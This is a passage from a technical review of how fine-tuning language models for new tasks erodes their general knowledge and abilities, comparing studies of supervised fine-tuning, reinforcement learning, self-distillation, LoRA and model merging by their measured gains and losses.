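Zhang and colleagues label these figures as percentages without saying whether they mean percentage points or a share of the starting score. They are percentage points, because almost every figure for the Llama model corresponds to a whole number of questions, which would be unlikely if they were relative changes. For example, 116 of MMLU-Pro's 969 engineering questions is 11.97%, and one of its 381 history questions is 0.26%.

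The Llama model's score fell by a net 371 questions out of 12,032 across all 14 subjects, or about 3.1 percentage points. Engineering, physics and chemistry make up 28% of the test but account for two thirds of that loss. The history score changed by only one question, but the test has just 381 history questions, so a real loss of two or three points could go undetected.

The training may have changed how the Llama model calculates, since the three subjects whose scores fell most require long calculations. Engineering problems also often need facts such as a specialised formula or a physical constant, so a loss of facts could explain the lower engineering score. But if the training had erased facts at random, scores in history and psychology, which depend heavily on recall, should have fallen too.

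Another possibility is that the models wrote the right number but not the letter beside it, as the Nemotron models did. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because mathematics questions also tend to have numerical options, and scores on them changed little. But better mathematical skill after the training could have hidden such errors.

Zhang and colleagues also examined Qwen2.5 with a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, each of which tends to correspond to one concept. The hundred features that changed most accounted for a quarter of the total change, and switching off the most-changed features quickly destroyed the model's performance on mathematics problems. Subjects that relied more on those features also tended to change more, with a correlation above 0.7. However, the test used only the four subjects with the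 largest changes and the four with the smallest, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Training on mathematics seems to have altered a limited set of features shared with other subjects that involve calculation.

They also added 220 questions from engineering and law to the training data, with answers written by the starting model. The more of these questions came from engineering, the better the adapted model did on other engineering questions. Since the starting model could already produce the added answers, the original loss probably did not come from an unavoidable shortage of room for engineering facts. However, the added answers may have protected the model's knowledge of formulas as well as its problem-solving methods. Asking the same questions with the necessary formula in the prompt would help separate these two effects. If the gap between the models closed, the missing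 formula would be the cause.

Unlike these smaller models, the 32-billion-weight LIMO model that Harmon and colleagues tested increased its share known from 76.5% to 83.2% in science and technology, a category that includes MMLU's engineering subject. The models, training settings and tests all differ, but it would be wrong to claim that LIMO generally damages scientific knowledge.

### Fine-tuning for one narrow job

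The two Panasonic models of Bakhtiari and colleagues had some of the smallest losses, falling by 1.26 and 0.05 points on MMLU. For the model with the larger loss, scores fell by 2.53 points in the humanities and by less than one point in each of MMLU's other groups (social sciences, science subjects and a mixed group). Bakhtiari and colleagues attribute the humanities loss mainly to a fall of about ten points on subjects related to moral reasoning.

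MMLU has 1,241 questions in its two moral subjects, moral scenarios and moral disputes. If the model's scores on both fell by ten points, it lost about 124 correct answers on them, out of roughly 177 lost overall. Most of these questions describe two actions and ask which of them are clearly wrong. Answering them requires judgement about what most people would accept, but few specific facts. So even this small loss probably consists largely of changed moral judgements rather than forgotten general knowledge.

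*RAFT* (2026) compares its method for fine-tuning on a professional field with less forgetting to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, MMLU scores for the starting model, the ordinarily fine-tuned model and the RAFT model differed by no more than two points in any of five domains. But the ordinarily fine-tuned models kept less of their general conversational ability and instruction following than the RAFT models.

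At the other extreme, Tang and colleagues found an average fall of 33.2 points in what they call general capabilities across their 19 mathematics, coding and nutrition models. The average covers 11 results, which the table sorts by the ability tested.

| Ability | Results averaged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions on format or content | 4 | 57.0 | 34.6 |
| Reading a passage and answering questions about it | 3 | 87.7 | 63.6 |
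| Planning | 1 | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Multilingual mathematics, scored as "answer-prefix accuracy" | 1 | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Replying in the user's language | 1 | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Recognising that a message is not about food | 1 | 98.8 | 22.6 |

None of the 11 tests requires a model to recall facts without a supplied passage, so the average gives almost no information about general knowledge, though it is strong evidence about usefulness. OCR-Nemotron-1.1, a coding model with 14 billion weights, lost 73.4 points on a test of conversational question answering about a given text.

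The average also gives each row equal weight, although the last two rows come from three nutrition models and the others from eight models each. Without those two rows, the average fall is 23.7 points. The models made large gains on the tasks they were fine-tuned for, from 11.3% to 56.0% on competition mathematics and from 20.1% to 55.5% on programming problems. A company that only wanted competition mathematics might accept the loss, but one whose users ask mathematics questions with instructions about format would see both the gain and the loss in the same reply.

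### Supervised and preference training on legal and medical data

Every developer uses different data, so comparing released models can't show whether the method or the data caused a loss. In *CapTrack*, Thede and colleagues used one fixed recipe to fine-tune seven instruction-tuned models: Qwen 3 with 4, 14 and 80 billion weights, Llama with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. They trained separate versions for law and medicine, with one pass through the data. Supervised training used 60,000 examples, half from the field and half general. Preference training used DPO on 126,000 pairs of answers, about 40% from the field. A third method applied preference training after supervised training.

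Thede and colleagues define forgetting as any systematic drift that worsens a model's capabilities, default behavior, or reliability in following instructions. They measured it with 30 benchmarks and about 14,500 questions, and they report each change as a percentage of the starting model's score. The next table shows the effect of supervised training on legal data, averaged over the model sizes in each family.

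| Ability | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Parametric knowledge" | −4.3% | −11.3% | little change |
| Covering the points that a good answer should contain | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of replies | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and emoji | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Multi-turn conversation also got worse, with Llama's score for keeping to earlier instructions falling by 16.6% and Gemma's by 10.2%. Every model family cited sources less accurately. The differences between families were large and consistent, and Thede and colleagues suspect they come from the data used in earlier training, which the developers do not fully disclose.

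Some of these changes might be welcome. Law firms, for example, may prefer shorter replies with no emoji. One test cut the question off the end of a long prompt and counted a refusal to respond as a failure. Gemma's score on it fell by 54.9%, but a model that declines to answer a question it has not received is not obviously worse. Thede and colleagues acknowledge this and leave users to judge which changes are harmful.

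Preference training alone left the "parametric knowledge" score largely intact and lowered Llama's reasoning score by 1.2%, compared with 8.2% after supervised training. When it followed supervised training, it reduced Llama's instruction-following loss from 13.5% to 1.7% and turned its loss in coverage into a gain of 4.8%. The general part of the preference data covers chat, reasoning and programming, so it may have retaught some of these habits instead of uncovering ones the model still had.

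Part of the difference could come from the learning rate, which was one fifth as high in preference training. Thede and colleagues chose the two rates to give similar performance in the new field, but the results in that field complicate the comparison. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, supervised training changed five of the seven models' scores by 1.5% or less. Both Gemma models gained between 1% and 2% there, which is small compared with an 11.3% loss elsewhere. When a second model compared medical advice from each adapted model with advice from its starting model, it preferred the adapted model's advice in 9% to 42% of cases after supervised training and in 69% to 89% after preference training. The preference data included ratings of medical advice, which gives preference training an advantage on that test.

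### What a knowledge score stands for

A model's knowledge score can stay stable while its other abilities change greatly. *CapTrack* reports that after training on legal data, the 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on an instruction-following test, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%. An evaluator using only the first two benchmarks would have missed that drop. The 0.4% gain is no evidence of improvement, because Thede and colleagues used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. If the model answered 70% of them correctly, the gain is about three questions.

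The multilingual tests are mathematics problems in ten languages and reading questions in six. A model that understood an Arabic question but answered it in English could fail the reading test. Tang and colleagues' nutrition models, which were trained on English descriptions, did switch to English, so part of the 16.4% may reflect a change in the language of their answers rather than lost knowledge. That change is still a failure for a user who needs a reply in Arabic.

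Conversely, a fall in a score labelled knowledge need not mean that a model has lost facts. The "parametric knowledge" score in *CapTrack* combines six benchmarks. Two of them, MMLU-Pro and PopQA, largely test facts. The other four test mathematics (one at school level and one harder) and programming (two benchmarks). Thede and colleagues report that mathematics and code drove the losses in this score. If the score is a plain average of the six changes, an average fall of 17% on the mathematics and programming benchmarks would account for Gemma's 11.3% loss with no change on either factual test.

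The label is reasonable if knowledge includes skills, as Thede and colleagues define it. But a reader who takes 11.3% as the share of facts Gemma forgot would be badly misled. MMLU has been treated as a measure of general capability because models that did well on it tended to do well on other tests. That holds fairly well between models of different sizes and generations. But adaptation changes particular abilities within one model, and here the test scores did not move together.

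### The alignment tax

The loss of abilities when developers train a model to behave well is called the alignment tax. Harmon and colleagues trace this use of the phrase to a 2024 paper by Lin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human preferences made models worse at things they had learned in pretraining. Harmon and colleagues also cite a study by Fernando and colleagues, in which supervised training followed by preference training lowered MMLU scores by about 2%.

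Newer evidence shows a similar loss of general knowledge and a greater loss of other abilities. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the results of training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a public collection of human judgements about which of two replies is more helpful. The scores below are from before training, after training on the whole collection, and after training on a random selection from it.

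| Test | Before | Whole collection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.78 | 66.22 | 68.22 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 80.55 | 70.68 | 80.20 |
| School science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 83.62 | 81.57 | 83.11 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 66.46 | 62.80 | 59.15 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.91 | 76.27 | 83.17 |
| Average of the five | 76.86 | 71.51 | 74.77 |
| Helpfulness score | 61.64 | 65.40 | 64.80 |

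The 2.56-point fall on MMLU is much larger than the choice of questions would explain, and is equivalent to a 3.4-point fall in the share of questions whose answers the model knows. Instruction following fell almost four times as far. On average, the model lost 5.35 points of general ability and gained 3.76 points of helpfulness. The random selection produced 84% of the gain in helpfulness with 39% of the loss in general ability, so much of the loss came from training on more data than the goal required. The programming result is the opposite, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the two adapted models differ by six of them.

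Meta had already put the starting model through instruction and preference training, so the figures measure the loss from a second round. A base model could lose more or less in its first round of alignment. Preference training in *CapTrack* also started from finished assistants, so both studies provide only limited evidence about that first loss.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The studies above report costs from almost nothing to more than 30 points. The table sets their headline figures side by side.

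| Study | Training | Measure | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhtiari and colleagues | questions on technical documents | MMLU, points | 0.05 or 1.26 |
| *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* | helpfulness preferences | average of five tests, points | 5.35 |
| Harmon and colleagues | instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 7B | share of answers that went from right to wrong, corrected | 8.2%, with 11.0% gained |
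| Thede and colleagues | legal data, Gemma | "parametric knowledge", relative change | 11.3% |
| Tang and colleagues | mathematics, code or nutrition | 11 tests without a closed-book test of facts, points | 33.2 |

The measured loss depends most on which ability is tested. When Shi and colleagues trained small models on new facts, scores collapsed on tests that require a written reply but barely changed on MMLU, which was scored from the probabilities of the answer options. An average over several tests therefore depends mostly on how many of them require written answers. Tang and colleagues would have reported a loss of 11 points if they had included only their planning test, and 75 points if they had included only their language test.

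Training data also affects the result when the test stays the same, as the two Panasonic models showed. Among the 7-billion-weight models trained on large sets of reasoning examples, the share known in liberal arts fell from 73.0% to 67.5% for OpenThinker3 and to 52.8% for the Nemotron model. A broad mixture of problems apparently does less damage than one kind of problem, but the Nemotron figure also includes replies that the scoring program misread.

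The choice of prompt and scoring method can add or remove several more points. Harmon and colleagues' figures for instruction tuning combine the effects of the training and a new prompt.

Finally, the studies use different units. Suppose a model's MMLU score falls from 70% to 67% because 8% of the questions went from right to wrong and 5% went from wrong to right. The accuracy drop is 3 points, or 4.3% in relative terms. The share of questions it knows falls from 60% to 56%, which is a drop of 4 points, or 6.7% in relative terms. Item-level forgetting is 8% before the correction for guessing and 4.7% after it. These figures range from 3 to 8, and all of them correctly describe the same change. The choice of unit can easily reverse the order of two studies, though it can't turn a loss of one point into a loss of 30. A relative fall of 11.3% is 9 points for a model that started at 80% and 4.5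 points for one that started at 40%, so readers need the starting score to tell which of the two losses in the table, 11.3% or 5.35 points, is larger.

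## How training choices change the cost

Developers who adapt a model choose a training method and its settings, most importantly the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each update). With the same model and data, these choices can change the loss of general knowledge from almost nothing to more than 30 points. Researchers disagree about which choice matters most. Some argue that supervised fine-tuning inherently causes forgetting because it trains a model on text the model didn't write. Others argue that it causes severe forgetting mainly when developers use overly aggressive settings.

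### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just written. Ordinary SFT is off-policy, since the answers come from a person or another model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared the two on four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each model learned one new task: following instructions, answering MMLU questions, or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop in scores on the other two tasks, a competition mathematics test, and two safety tests.

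SFT used correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score better than the rest of the group. The table gives gains and losses in points for the two larger models. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
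|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning lost less than those trained with SFT in all six comparisons and gained more in three. SFT also damaged performance in ordinary conversation. On a test that compares chat replies with GPT-4's, the Llama model won 41.6% of the time before training, 11.6% after SFT on MMLU questions, and 41.2% after reinforcement learning on them.

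Apart from the source of the answers, GRPO differs from SFT in that it usually includes a penalty for departing from the starting model and weights each answer by how it compares with the others in its group. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and saw similar results, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older method without the group comparison. Models trained with it learned less but still forgot little in most cases.

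The paper's best evidence that training on a model's own answers limits forgetting comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Two Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of every pass through the data, then trained on the correct ones with ordinary SFT. They matched or beat normal SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Training only on answers that the starting model had written before the first pass still caused severe forgetting.

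The SFT runs may have caused forgetting because their training was too aggressive. In the runs that used the starting model's own answers, cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but the models then fell short of the new-task score reached at the higher rate, even after ten passes instead of two. If this held generally, SFT would always cause some forgetting when it improved performance on a new task.

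### Why the source of the answers might matter

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method has to move the model. Suppose a model gives one of four replies to a question. Two are correct, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and two are wrong, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. Training that only discards wrong replies raises the correct ones to 0.75 and 0.25. KL divergence measures this change as the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's replies. Both ratios are 2.5, so the divergence is log 2.5, or about 0.9 nats.

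SFT on a demonstration of the second correct reply pushes that reply's probability from 0.1 toward 1, so the divergence from the starting model approaches log 10, or 2.3 nats. If the starting model would write the demonstrated reply once in a thousand attempts, the divergence approaches 6.9 nats. All three outcomes solve the task equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the solution closest to the starting model.

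The comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used dozens of 3-billion-parameter Qwen models per method, trained with different settings, so it doesn't rest on one badly chosen run. As accuracy on the new task rose, reinforcement learning left scores on the six general benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. A model's divergence from its starting version, measured only on the new task, predicted how much prior ability it lost, accounting for 96% of the variation in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models.

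The same paper gives the best reason to doubt that SFT itself is at fault. The classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the researchers could find the correct labels closest to what the classifier already predicted. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of gain and loss. On this evidence, the damage comes from unfamiliar answers, and a developer who can find familiar ones can use SFT safely.

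Distance from the starting model only partly explains forgetting, though. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across two small models. When the 1-billion-weight Llama model learned MMLU questions from its own earlier answers instead of the larger model's, it diverged less (39.3 against 48.4) but lost more elsewhere (34.6 points against 28.9). In a simple simulation, they found that reinforcement learning also causes forgetting if the new task is far enough from anything the model already does.

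### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many developers have only examples of good ones. For this case, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, sees the question and an example answer. The other, the student, sees only the question and writes an answer. Training moves the student's probability for each next token in that answer toward the teacher's, so the student learns from the example through text it wrote itself.

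On a task that required choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when given the example answers. The model given those answers, which serves as the teacher in SDFT, also stayed closer to the starting model (0.68 nats) than a model trained by SFT did (1.26 nats). In the paper's tests, SDFT was the only method that improved performance on the new task without significant loss elsewhere.

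SDFT helped most clearly when the training examples lacked something the model already did well. Olmo 3 7B Think writes long reasoning before it answers. After SFT on medical answers that contained no reasoning, its medical accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average reply shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. After SDFT on the same data, accuracy rose to 43.7% and replies averaged 4,180 tokens. SFT made the model worse even at the task it was meant to improve, so the model didn't lose old abilities in exchange for new ones.

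*Learning without Overwriting*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, formalizes the argument that SFT causes forgetting by nature, modeling reasoning as paths through a graph. In this model, if old correct paths conflict with the new task, SFT drives their probability toward zero as training continues, while self-distillation changes only a few points of the graph. The theorem doesn't establish how often the paths of two real tasks conflict, and a developer can stop training long before the limit.

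### Smaller updates

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate prevented much of the loss of general capabilities and kept performance in the new field comparable. They acknowledged that a smaller learning rate does not eliminate the loss in every case.

Joshi and colleagues then reran experiments from the papers that favour on-policy training, starting with the tool task. They trained the same Qwen model on it with two sets of SFT settings. The table gives scores in per cent, with an average over the six general benchmarks that the self-distillation paper used.

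| Run | Tool task | MMLU | Following instructions | Programming | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.24 | 71.76 | 73.26 | 64.02 | 64.97 |
| SFT, rate 10⁻⁵, batch 16 | 66.32 | 71.57 | 69.86 | 61.18 | 63.54 |
| SFT, rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, batch 64 | 67.35 | 70.48 | 40.05 | 47.36 | 54.26 |
| SDFT, rate 10⁻⁵, batch 64 | 67.35 | 71.57 | 69.11 | 65.44 | 64.39 |

The gentler SFT run scored 1.03 points lower on the tool task but kept 9.27 points more elsewhere. The tool task has only 97 test questions, so that gap is one question per run. A developer who picked the run with the better tool score would have lost 30 points on instruction following. The self-distillation paper picked its SFT baselines by their score on the new task alone. MMLU fell by 0.19 points in the gentler run and 1.28 in the more aggressive one, so neither did much harm to general knowledge as measured by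 MMLU.

Joshi and colleagues also repeated four of the comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*, averaging each result over three runs. They tested SFT with the original settings as best they could determine them, SFT with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch, and GRPO.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings: gain | Loss | SFT, gentler settings: gain | Loss | RL: gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
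| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.34 | 33.00 | 12.13 | −0.55 | 11.95 | 1.22 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | 22.56 | 25.92 | 18.16 | 1.60 | 21.39 | 1.97 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.32 | 24.00 | 6.23 | 2.72 | 8.65 | 0.09 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.25 | 20.77 | 24.61 | 3.88 | 21.60 | 0.26 |

Gentler settings reduced the loss by 17 to 34 points. With them, SFT and reinforcement learning differ by less than four points of loss in every row, and SFT lost slightly less in the first two. On MMLU, the gentler settings also raised the gain. The comparison somewhat favours SFT, because the researchers looked for better SFT settings but ran GRPO only with the settings they had traced. Even so, most of the forgetting in the original experiments evidently came from the harsher training settings.

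Batch size may partly explain why a smaller learning rate failed in the earlier test. Two passes through 12,000 examples give about 188 updates with a batch of 128, the size in the original MMLU runs, and 1,500 with a batch of 16. With a low rate and a large batch, training makes only a few small updates and ends before the model has learned the new task. Joshi and colleagues found that, at low learning rates, a batch of 16 generally matched or improved on the gains of larger batches without more forgetting. A third pass through the data helped only slightly. But batch size can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier test included ten passes, which gave five times as many updates, and trained the model on its own old answers.

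The learning rate used in *Retaining by Doing* is uncertain. Its appendix lists 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the larger models, while Joshi and colleagues took 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the paper's released training script. The lower figure may describe only the reinforcement learning runs. Because the learning rate is the setting that matters most, a reader who repeated the experiment from the appendix alone would probably see far less forgetting than the paper reports.

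Learning rate also affects how much a model retains when it learns several tasks in a row. In one experiment, the Qwen model was trained on chemistry questions and then on the tool task. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in both stages, SFT reached 64.26% on the tool task, but the model lost much of what it had learned about chemistry. When the researchers changed only the second stage, to a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, the model learned both tasks and kept its general abilities about as well as with self-distillation.

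Nobody has fully explained why small steps cause less forgetting, but the effect fits Marek and colleagues' finding that higher learning rates cause more forgetting even when the final fit to the new text is the same. *RL's Razor* provides unanswered evidence for the other side. It compared many settings and still found a steep loss for SFT on mathematics, a task Joshi and colleagues didn't train on.

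### Choosing by gain and loss together

If many settings give similar gains, the rule for choosing among them largely determines how much a model forgets. Joshi and colleagues propose choosing by joint utility,

joint utility = gain on the new task − average loss on earlier abilities,

with both in percentage points and the loss averaged over their nine benchmark categories. Their other rule sets a forgetting budget, which is the largest average loss a developer will accept, and picks the run with the highest gain among those within it.

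The chemistry task shows how the rules differ. The researchers trained the Qwen model with 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size, three times each. They chose a combination on one set of questions and reported its results on another. One combination (a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16) gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, for a joint utility of 33.2. Another gained 36.8 and lost 8.5, for a joint utility of 28.3.

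A developer who considers only the new task would choose the second combination, which gains 2.2 more points in chemistry but loses 7.1 more points of general ability. One who maximizes joint utility, or who limits the general loss to two points, would choose the first. A three-point limit would also allow another combination, which gained 35.6 points. A developer should prefer the second combination only if a point of general ability is worth less than about 0.31 (2.2/7.1) of a point in chemistry, which may well be true for a company that will use the model only for chemistry.

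Self-distillation needs the same care. On chemistry, the SDFT run with the best joint utility gained 37.0 points and lost 3.2, while the run with the highest gain gained about 38.3 and lost 6.4. When both methods were tuned for joint utility, SFT and SDFT scored nearly the same on that measure, with 33.2 and 33.8 on chemistry and 25.8 and 26.4 on the tool task.

On US bar exam questions, SFT did not match SDFT, the on-policy method, even after careful tuning. The SFT run chosen by gain and loss together gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while the SDFT run gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. No other SFT setting had a better trade-off, and choosing by gain alone led to the same run. The largest difference was in competition mathematics, where scores fell by about 19 points after SFT and by 2 after SDFT. A researcher who tested only chemistry and tool use could easily have concluded that careful tuning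 always makes SFT as good as SDFT.

Weighting gain and loss equally is a convention, and the average loss depends on which abilities the suite includes. In the jointly chosen SFT runs, MMLU scores fell by 0.28 points after training on chemistry, 0.25 after the tool task and 0.21 after the bar exam questions. A developer who cared only about general knowledge, and trusted MMLU to measure it, would conclude that all three adaptations did almost no harm, because the losses are mainly on tests that require written replies.

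SDFT has a wider range of learning rates between mild and catastrophic forgetting than SFT does, so a poorly chosen rate does less harm. But the student has to generate answers during training, which Joshi and colleagues estimate makes training 1.9 times as expensive as SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time. SDFT also has an extra setting to tune, the speed at which the teacher follows the student.

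SDFT's advantage might come partly from its softer targets, since the teacher spreads its probability over several plausible tokens while an SFT example allows only one. Zhu and colleagues tested a method that keeps the teacher but trains on the fixed example answers. After training on tool use, four models learned more than with SFT, but their average on five general benchmarks was less than one point higher, so softer targets alone evidently protect little general knowledge. SDFT preserved more general knowledge than this method on three of the four models, but it also learned less tool use than SFT on three of the four.

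### Testing fewer abilities

A small company may not be able to afford to run nine benchmarks on dozens of trained models. Joshi and colleagues found that losses on most of the nine moved together as the training settings changed, so a few tests might be enough to choose a setting.

The chemistry task was used to look for three benchmarks that could replace the full suite of nine. For 23 of the 84 possible groups of three, joint utility calculated from the group alone led to the same choice of SFT run and SDFT run as the full suite. One of these 23 groups, consisting of MMLU, MATH (competition problems) and WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests), was then checked on the tool task and the bar exam questions. It led to the same choices as the full suite on both, for both methods. So did 11 of the other 22 groups, so there is nothing special about these three benchmarks.

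MMLU probably had little effect on the researchers' choice of settings. They compared settings on 503 MMLU questions, and the 1.09-point difference between the two SFT runs on the tool task would be about five of those questions. MATH and WildGuardTest scores fall much further when training is too aggressive, so they separate the settings more clearly.

The correlation is also limited to one model and one training set, where a setting that damages mathematics tends to damage other abilities as well. It doesn't show that all abilities suffer equally, or that they change together when the data or the model is different. None of the nine categories tests other languages, so no group of three could have revealed a loss like the multilingual one that *CapTrack* recorded in its largest Qwen model.

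A developer can also test fewer settings. Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest batch and the middle learning rate. If the average loss is above two points, the developer tries a lower rate next, and otherwise a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range. A final run checks whether a larger batch does better. With seven rates, this takes four runs instead of 21. On their existing results, the search found the best SFT run for chemistry and tool use. For the bar exam, it found a run whose joint utility was 2.72 points lower than the best.

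Neither how far the weights moved nor how well the model fitted the new data distinguished runs that forgot badly from runs that didn't. The divergence measure from *RL's Razor* might detect forgetting without general benchmarks, since a developer can calculate it from the new task alone, but its results have been mixed, so it can't yet replace a direct test of general knowledge.

### LoRA and merged models

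Developers often use LoRA in the hope that the model will forget less. The classic evidence is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics, then measured scores on general tests. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, the LoRA model scored 0.617 and the fully fine-tuned model 0.545. After instruction tuning on code, the scores were 0.509 and 0.414. On mathematics, the two methods caused almost equal forgetting.

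A method that learns less will usually forget less, as in the Panasonic experiment. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) controlled for this by comparing models that fit the new task equally well, and LoRA still forgot less. But at a high enough learning rate, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Its advantage therefore depends on the learning rate, which also determines how much SFT forgets.

LoRA does not prevent forgetting by itself. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA improved scores on the new task but substantially lowered them on the original ones. Penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for the old tasks reduced that drop by about four points. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further, but the model learned less, or learned more slowly.

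Merging mixes two finished models by averaging their weights. A merge of the starting and adapted models has the weights

W₀ + t(W₁ − W₀),

where W₀ are the starting weights, W₁ are the adapted ones and t is between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the developer has the starting model back, and at t = 1 the adapted one. The values in between offer a range of compromises without any further training. This is attractive only if the model keeps most of its new skill at a value of t that restores most of its old abilities, and nothing guarantees that such a value exists.

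Harmon and colleagues found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting, and their merged OpenThinker3 often failed to finish an answer. Thede and colleagues found no remedy that worked for every model family in *CapTrack*. Lin and colleagues tested LoRA, model averaging, a penalty on weight changes and a new method that weights some tokens more than others in the training loss. The new method gave the best balance overall, but none of the four removed the trade-off. LoRA and merging are therefore best seen as settings to tune, like the learning rate.

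### The curve of gain against loss

Each training run produces a gain on the target task and a loss of general knowledge, and both can vary with the training settings. The useful runs are those that no other run beats on both measures, sometimes called the Pareto frontier. The bar exam results roughly outline this frontier for each method.

| Rule for choosing the run | SFT gain | SDFT gain |
|---|---|---|
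| Loss of at most 2 points | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Loss of at most 3 points | 7.3 | 18.5 |
| Best joint utility | 23.3 (loss 9.9) | 26.7 (loss 5.4) |

In the first row, the methods seem about equally good, since the difference is close to the variation between repeated runs. In the second, SDFT gains more than twice as much as SFT. All the rows describe the same model, data and tests, so a paper that reported only one row could support either side of the dispute, depending on which it chose. SFT's loss of general knowledge also varies in this table, from under two points for a small gain to about ten for a large one, and most of the improvement comes with the larger loss.

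Loss figures are uninformative without the corresponding gains, because a model can keep its general knowledge by learning little. When Zhu and colleagues trained three models on questions about recent news, SDFT preserved performance on general benchmarks better than SFT for all three. But the SDFT models answered only 6% to 10% of the news questions correctly, against 36% to 48% for SFT. This result may depend on tuning, since every method used the same learning rate. In the original SDFT paper, a model trained on facts about 2025 natural disasters answered 89% of questions correctly after SDFT and 80% after SFT. A fair comparison would measure both methods' losses at the same gain, or their gains at the same loss.

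A curve shows only the best settings that someone tried, so a wider search can move it toward smaller losses but never away from them. If researchers draw it through the luckiest of many noisy runs, it will look better than a new run would turn out. Repeating runs and using separate questions for choosing settings and reporting results reduces this bias. A curve also applies only to one model, one dataset and one set of tests. Changing any of these can change the order of two methods, as it did between chemistry and the bar exam.

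Most published estimates of forgetting are single points of this kind. Luo and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, and Thede and colleagues used one recipe per method. The companies that released the models in Harmon and colleagues' comparison may have tried many settings, but outsiders can test only the released versions. Each measured loss is the result of one recipe, so it gives only an upper limit on the loss the method must cause to achieve the same gain. The reruns by Joshi and colleagues suggest that the necessary loss can be more than 20 points lower.
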